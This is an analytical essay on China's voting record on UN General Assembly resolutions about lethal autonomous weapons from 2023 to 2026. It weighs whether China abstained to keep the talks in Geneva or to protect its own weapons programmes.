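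China welcomed the group's final report of September 2026, which contains a characterisation of LAWS, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes to the report, some of them fundamental, so the final wording may differ from the December draft. If the core of the draft characterisation survived, China has accepted a far broader definition than the one it proposed in 2018. This does not mean it agreed to ban more weapons, because the definition only settles which weapons the talks cover. China can still want to prohibit only those with all five characteristics.

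## What China's votes from 2023 on reveal about its reasons

China says it abstained because it objected to moving discussion of autonomous weapons from Geneva to New York. A competing explanation is that China wants to stay free to build them, and abstained because a vote against would have aligned it with Russia and contradicted its professed support for a treaty.

The explanations predict different votes. If China objects only to the forum, it should always support the expert group and withhold support only when the General Assembly starts its own process. But if China is protecting its weapons, it should withhold support from any text that points towards limits on them, whatever the forum.

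### The record since 2023

The table shows how four governments voted in the First Committee on the first two LAWS drafts and on the paragraphs voted on separately. The 2023 votes come from the UN General Assembly's verbatim record, and the 2024 votes from its report on the Committee's work.

| | China | United States | Russia | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 draft as a whole (Resolution 78/241) | Abstained | In favour | Against | Against |
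| 11 paragraphs of the 2023 draft | 1 in favour, 10 abstentions | 11 in favour | 4 against, 7 abstentions | 1 in favour, 3 against, 7 abstentions |
| 2024 draft as a whole (Resolution 79/62) | Abstained | In favour | Against | Abstained |
| 19 paragraphs of the 2024 draft | 19 abstentions | 18 in favour, 1 abstention | 10 against, 9 abstentions | 15 in favour, 2 against, 2 abstentions |

The Committee approved the 2023 draft by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it by 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions. In thirty votes on individual paragraphs over the two years, China voted in favour once and never against.

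In 2025 the Assembly adopted a third text, Resolution 80/57, by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will gives these totals without naming the states, and lists an explanation of vote from China without quoting it, so its record does not show whether China abstained again. If it did, it was one of only 7 abstaining states, down from 15 a year earlier, while the number of votes against had doubled.

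A fourth vote probably followed in autumn 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives a total that matches none of the earlier LAWS votes, but the total does not show how China voted.

### Before there were any New York talks

In Resolution 78/241, the Assembly asked only for a report and set up no consultations. China still abstained, so the two days of talks that the Assembly added a year later cannot fully explain China's abstention in 2024.

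Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania voted as one would expect of states that objected to the New York consultations. All five supported the 2023 draft and abstained in 2024 after the text changed, whereas China abstained in both years. In the 2024 paragraph votes, Poland opposed all five paragraphs on the consultations and the other four states abstained on them. The five may also have had other motives, since none of them supported the paragraph noting the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty.

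China could reply that the move to New York began with the report. Russia argued this in 2023, when its delegate told the Committee that the wording clearly showed an intention to shift the discussion to the United Nations. He also voted against putting LAWS on the Assembly's next agenda. South Africa supported the draft as a whole but abstained on the request for a report, partly out of respect for the integrity of the Geneva process and partly because of the cost.

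Events largely proved them right. Austria presented its 2024 draft as a response to the report, and the New York consultations were held to discuss that report. A government that wanted to keep the subject in Geneva had good reason to resist the first step, because later steps would be harder to stop.

With this reply, the forum explanation still holds for most of the 2023 text, but not for its first operative paragraph, which backs the expert group. China was one of twelve states that abstained on that paragraph, while 154 voted for it and none voted against.

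The reply also doesn't explain why South Korea and Australia, which had the same worry, voted for the draft. South Korea told the Committee that the expert group should remain the "central and unique forum". Australia opposed any parallel process but thought the report could give the Geneva talks more momentum.

Pakistan is the most awkward comparison for China because it voted in favour despite having a very similar policy. Its delegate wanted the expert group to continue its work "with a view to developing international rules through a new protocol", with both prohibitions and regulations. China's declared policy is a binding treaty, negotiated in Geneva, that bans some weapons. Pakistan voted for the 2023 draft because the text let the wider UN membership give its views, and in 2024 it also voted for the New York consultations.

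China has a much larger arms industry to protect than Pakistan does, which favours the second explanation. But Pakistan also has a stronger reason to want limits, because its main rival, India, can outspend it.

### The nineteen paragraphs of 2024

Paragraph votes let a government show which parts of a text it dislikes. The next table lists eight of the Committee's nineteen paragraph votes, with the totals for, against and abstaining, in that order.

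| What the paragraph does | Total | China | United States | Russia | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls Resolution 78/241 | 146–1–9 | Abstained | For | Against | For |
| Affirms that international law applies | 142–1–11 | Abstained | For | Abstained | Against |
| Notes the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty | 135–2–19 | Abstained | Abstained | Against | For |
| Welcomes his report (paragraph 1) | 143–1–12 | Abstained | For | Abstained | For |
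| Notes the urgency of the matter and points to the expert group (paragraph 2) | 145–0–9 | Abstained | For | Abstained | For |
| Asks for a comprehensive and inclusive approach (paragraph 6) | 148–0–8 | Abstained | For | Abstained | For |
| Sets up the New York consultations (paragraph 7) | 133–3–19 | Abstained | For | Against | Abstained |
| Puts LAWS on the next agenda (paragraph 12) | 144–2–9 | Abstained | For | Against | For |

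The paragraph votes of India and Russia show roughly what each government disliked. India's votes match its stated reasons. It had called parallel processes a duplication, and it abstained on two of the five paragraphs about New York. It had also objected to the draft's references to human rights law and international criminal law, and it opposed the paragraph on international law. It supported fifteen of the others. Russia opposed every paragraph on the Assembly's own role but only abstained on the expert group and the urgency of the matter.

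China's votes don't support such a guess about its reasons. It abstained on setting up talks in New York, which fits the forum explanation, but it also abstained on a paragraph that steers governments towards the expert group, which does not fit it.

The best test of China's reasons would have been a separate vote on paragraphs 3 to 5, which a government that wanted the talks held only in Geneva should have supported. No delegation asked for one, so China never had to take a position on those paragraphs alone.

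Paragraph 2 is the closest substitute, though an imperfect one. It refers to dealing with these weapons "with utmost urgency", and a government that wants to wait until conditions are ripe might abstain because of those words alone. If China did, it was objecting to the pace as well as the forum, so the forum is again only part of the explanation.

China says it wants a binding treaty, so its decision not to support a paragraph that merely noted Secretary-General António Guterres's repeated calls for one looks more damaging. According to the Associated Press, however, Guterres wanted negotiations to start by 2026. China rejects negotiations before states agree on what they are regulating, so it could favour a treaty and still dislike this call for one.

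The other votes on the paragraph are further reason not to treat a state's vote on it as a vote for or against a treaty. India voted in favour, although it doubts the need for new law more than China does, while South Africa abstained.

### Whether a blanket abstention means anything

Only three other states, Fiji, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, abstained on all nineteen paragraphs. Such a uniform record may reflect a working habit, since a delegation instructed to abstain on a draft may find it easier to abstain on every paragraph without taking a view on any of them.

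China seems to abstain on individual paragraphs as well as the whole draft on other subjects too. At the same session, it abstained on a draft about the legacy of nuclear weapons and on six of its paragraphs that were voted on separately. But in 2023 it voted for one preambular paragraph of the LAWS draft, which Russia, Iran and Israel had declined to support, while abstaining on the rest.

China's habit of abstaining matters most when interpreting its vote on the paragraph on international law. Its 2022 working paper requires acceptable weapons to comply with international humanitarian law, so the abstention probably does not mean that China doubts whether the law of war covers autonomous weapons at all. A delegation that abstained on everything, or that shared India's dislike of the human rights references, would have cast the same vote.

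The nineteen abstentions are therefore weak evidence about any single paragraph. Together they still count against the explanation that China objected only to New York as the forum, because China could have voted for every paragraph unrelated to that objection. Romania nearly did this, voting for thirteen paragraphs and abstaining on the five about the consultations and the one about the Secretary-General's treaty calls.

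Canada, Czechia, Singapore, South Africa and South Korea registered their doubts about discussing the issue in New York by abstaining on paragraph 7, but still voted for the resolution as a whole. China could have done the same, or it could have supported paragraph 2 and abstained on the rest.

### How China votes on treaties made elsewhere

China's votes on other weapons suggest that it does not object on principle to making arms rules outside the CCW. On the day of the 2023 LAWS vote, China also voted in the Committee for drafts supporting the treaties that ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, although it has joined neither treaty. Groups of willing governments had negotiated both treaties outside the CCW, and Iran and Pakistan gave the negotiations outside the UN as a reason for abstaining on the cluster munitions draft. Russia voted against both drafts, and India and the United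 States abstained on both.

China also voted that day for a draft supporting the Arms Trade Treaty, which it had joined in 2020. The General Assembly adopted the treaty by majority vote in 2013 after a conference failed to reach consensus, and Cuba still objects that the vote was premature. In 2024 China co-sponsored a Russian draft on arms control agreements, which the Committee approved despite 53 votes against. These cases suggest that China accepts decisions by majority vote when it expects to be on the winning side.

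These votes count against both explanations. They show that China can tolerate treaties made outside the CCW, so it does not insist on one forum as a general rule. They also show that China will vote for resolutions supporting bans on weapons it keeps. If it was willing to do that for mines, a wish to keep autonomous weapons would not by itself have stopped it from supporting a LAWS resolution that banned nothing.

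Unlike the rules on mines and cluster munitions, those on LAWS are still unwritten. Voting for a finished treaty has almost no consequences for a non-member, because the text is fixed and does not bind it. But if China votes for a process that is still under way, it can help produce standards that other states will later cite against it, whether or not it signs them.

This suggests a narrower explanation, that China wants to control the terms of any future rules. On this reading, China cares about the forum because the consensus rule gives it that control, and it wants control because it has weapons it may want to keep. The two original explanations then describe the same interest, and a single abstention is not enough to tell them apart.

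### The resolution on military AI

A related vote supports this narrower explanation. In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea introduced a resolution on artificial intelligence in the military domain as a whole (draft L.43, later Resolution 79/239). Like Resolution 78/241, it led to a report by the Secretary-General. China neither opposed it nor abstained, although it had declined to support the same first step in the General Assembly for LAWS.

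Part of the reason may be that no expert group was already negotiating over military AI in general, so the Assembly's work did not compete with the talks in Geneva. Belarus was more protective of Geneva's role on this subject than China was. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, its delegate says that states should deal with military AI in existing bodies, including the expert group on LAWS, and that Belarus had abstained in 2024 and would do so again.

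The sponsors were also careful not to suggest that they were working towards a treaty. The Dutch delegate who introduced a follow-up draft in 2025 promised a "gradual step by step approach" with no fixed endpoint. The draft's new element was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. According to Reaching Critical Will, seven delegations explained their votes on that draft, but China was not one of them. It did explain its vote on the LAWS draft.

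A government that wanted to shield every military use of AI from scrutiny would have had reason to resist here too. China apparently did not feel threatened by a general discussion that would not end in a treaty. The LAWS resolutions were different because many of their supporters openly wanted them to lead to binding rules.

### What came of the New York consultations

The consultations took place in May 2025. If they had begun to replace the expert group, China's caution would look justified. Russia had opposed the consultations, and six months later its delegate dismissed them, telling the Committee that they had amounted to a limited number of states repeating well-known positions, according to UN Transcripts.

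Russia had an interest in calling the meeting a waste of time, since it was arguing against similar exchanges on military AI. Yet by late 2025 it was describing a meeting with too little substance to undermine the Geneva talks, which is hard to reconcile with its 2024 warning that a parallel track would undermine them.

China could not have known this when it voted in 2024. But if it abstained mainly because it feared a rival forum, that reason should have weakened after May 2025. Its vote on Resolution 80/57 and its explanation of that vote are therefore a better test of this motive than its vote on Resolution 79/62.

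### Why weapons programmes do not prove the motive

The second explanation is appealing largely because of the weapons China is developing. According to Mako, China's proposed ban would not cover some of them, so it is natural to conclude that China abstained to protect them.

An autonomous weapons programme gives a government a reason to be wary of new rules, but governments with such programmes voted in all three ways. The votes therefore do not support a direct link between having a programme and abstaining. The United States has autonomous weapons programmes and voted for the drafts of 2023 and 2024, as did France and the United Kingdom. Russia also has such programmes and voted against both drafts. Fiji, which has no known programme, abstained on the same nineteen paragraphs as China.

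A vote in favour can mean little. The United States voted for the resolution in 2024, yet *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) traces the strongest resistance to a treaty at the CCW's 2026 Review Conference mostly to the United States and Russia. The US government had changed in between, but the 2024 vote had not committed the country to anything.

This weakens the idea that China abstained to keep its freedom of action, because a vote in favour would not have legally restricted it and would have somewhat improved its reputation. The second explanation works only if China took the political weight of these resolutions more seriously than the United States did, or did not want to break openly with Russia. Both are plausible, but neither follows from the existence of a weapons programme.

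Negotiations would provide better evidence than votes of which such weapons China wants to keep, if any, because it would have to accept or reject particular limits. Its 2022 proposal for a very narrow ban is evidence of this kind. The Review Conference might have provided more. But Russia blocked the opening session over the European Union's speaking rights, according to Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official whom Deen quotes, and the parties spent the whole week in informal meetings. If other parties propose limits in the 2027 and 2028 talks, China will have to say which ones it would accept.
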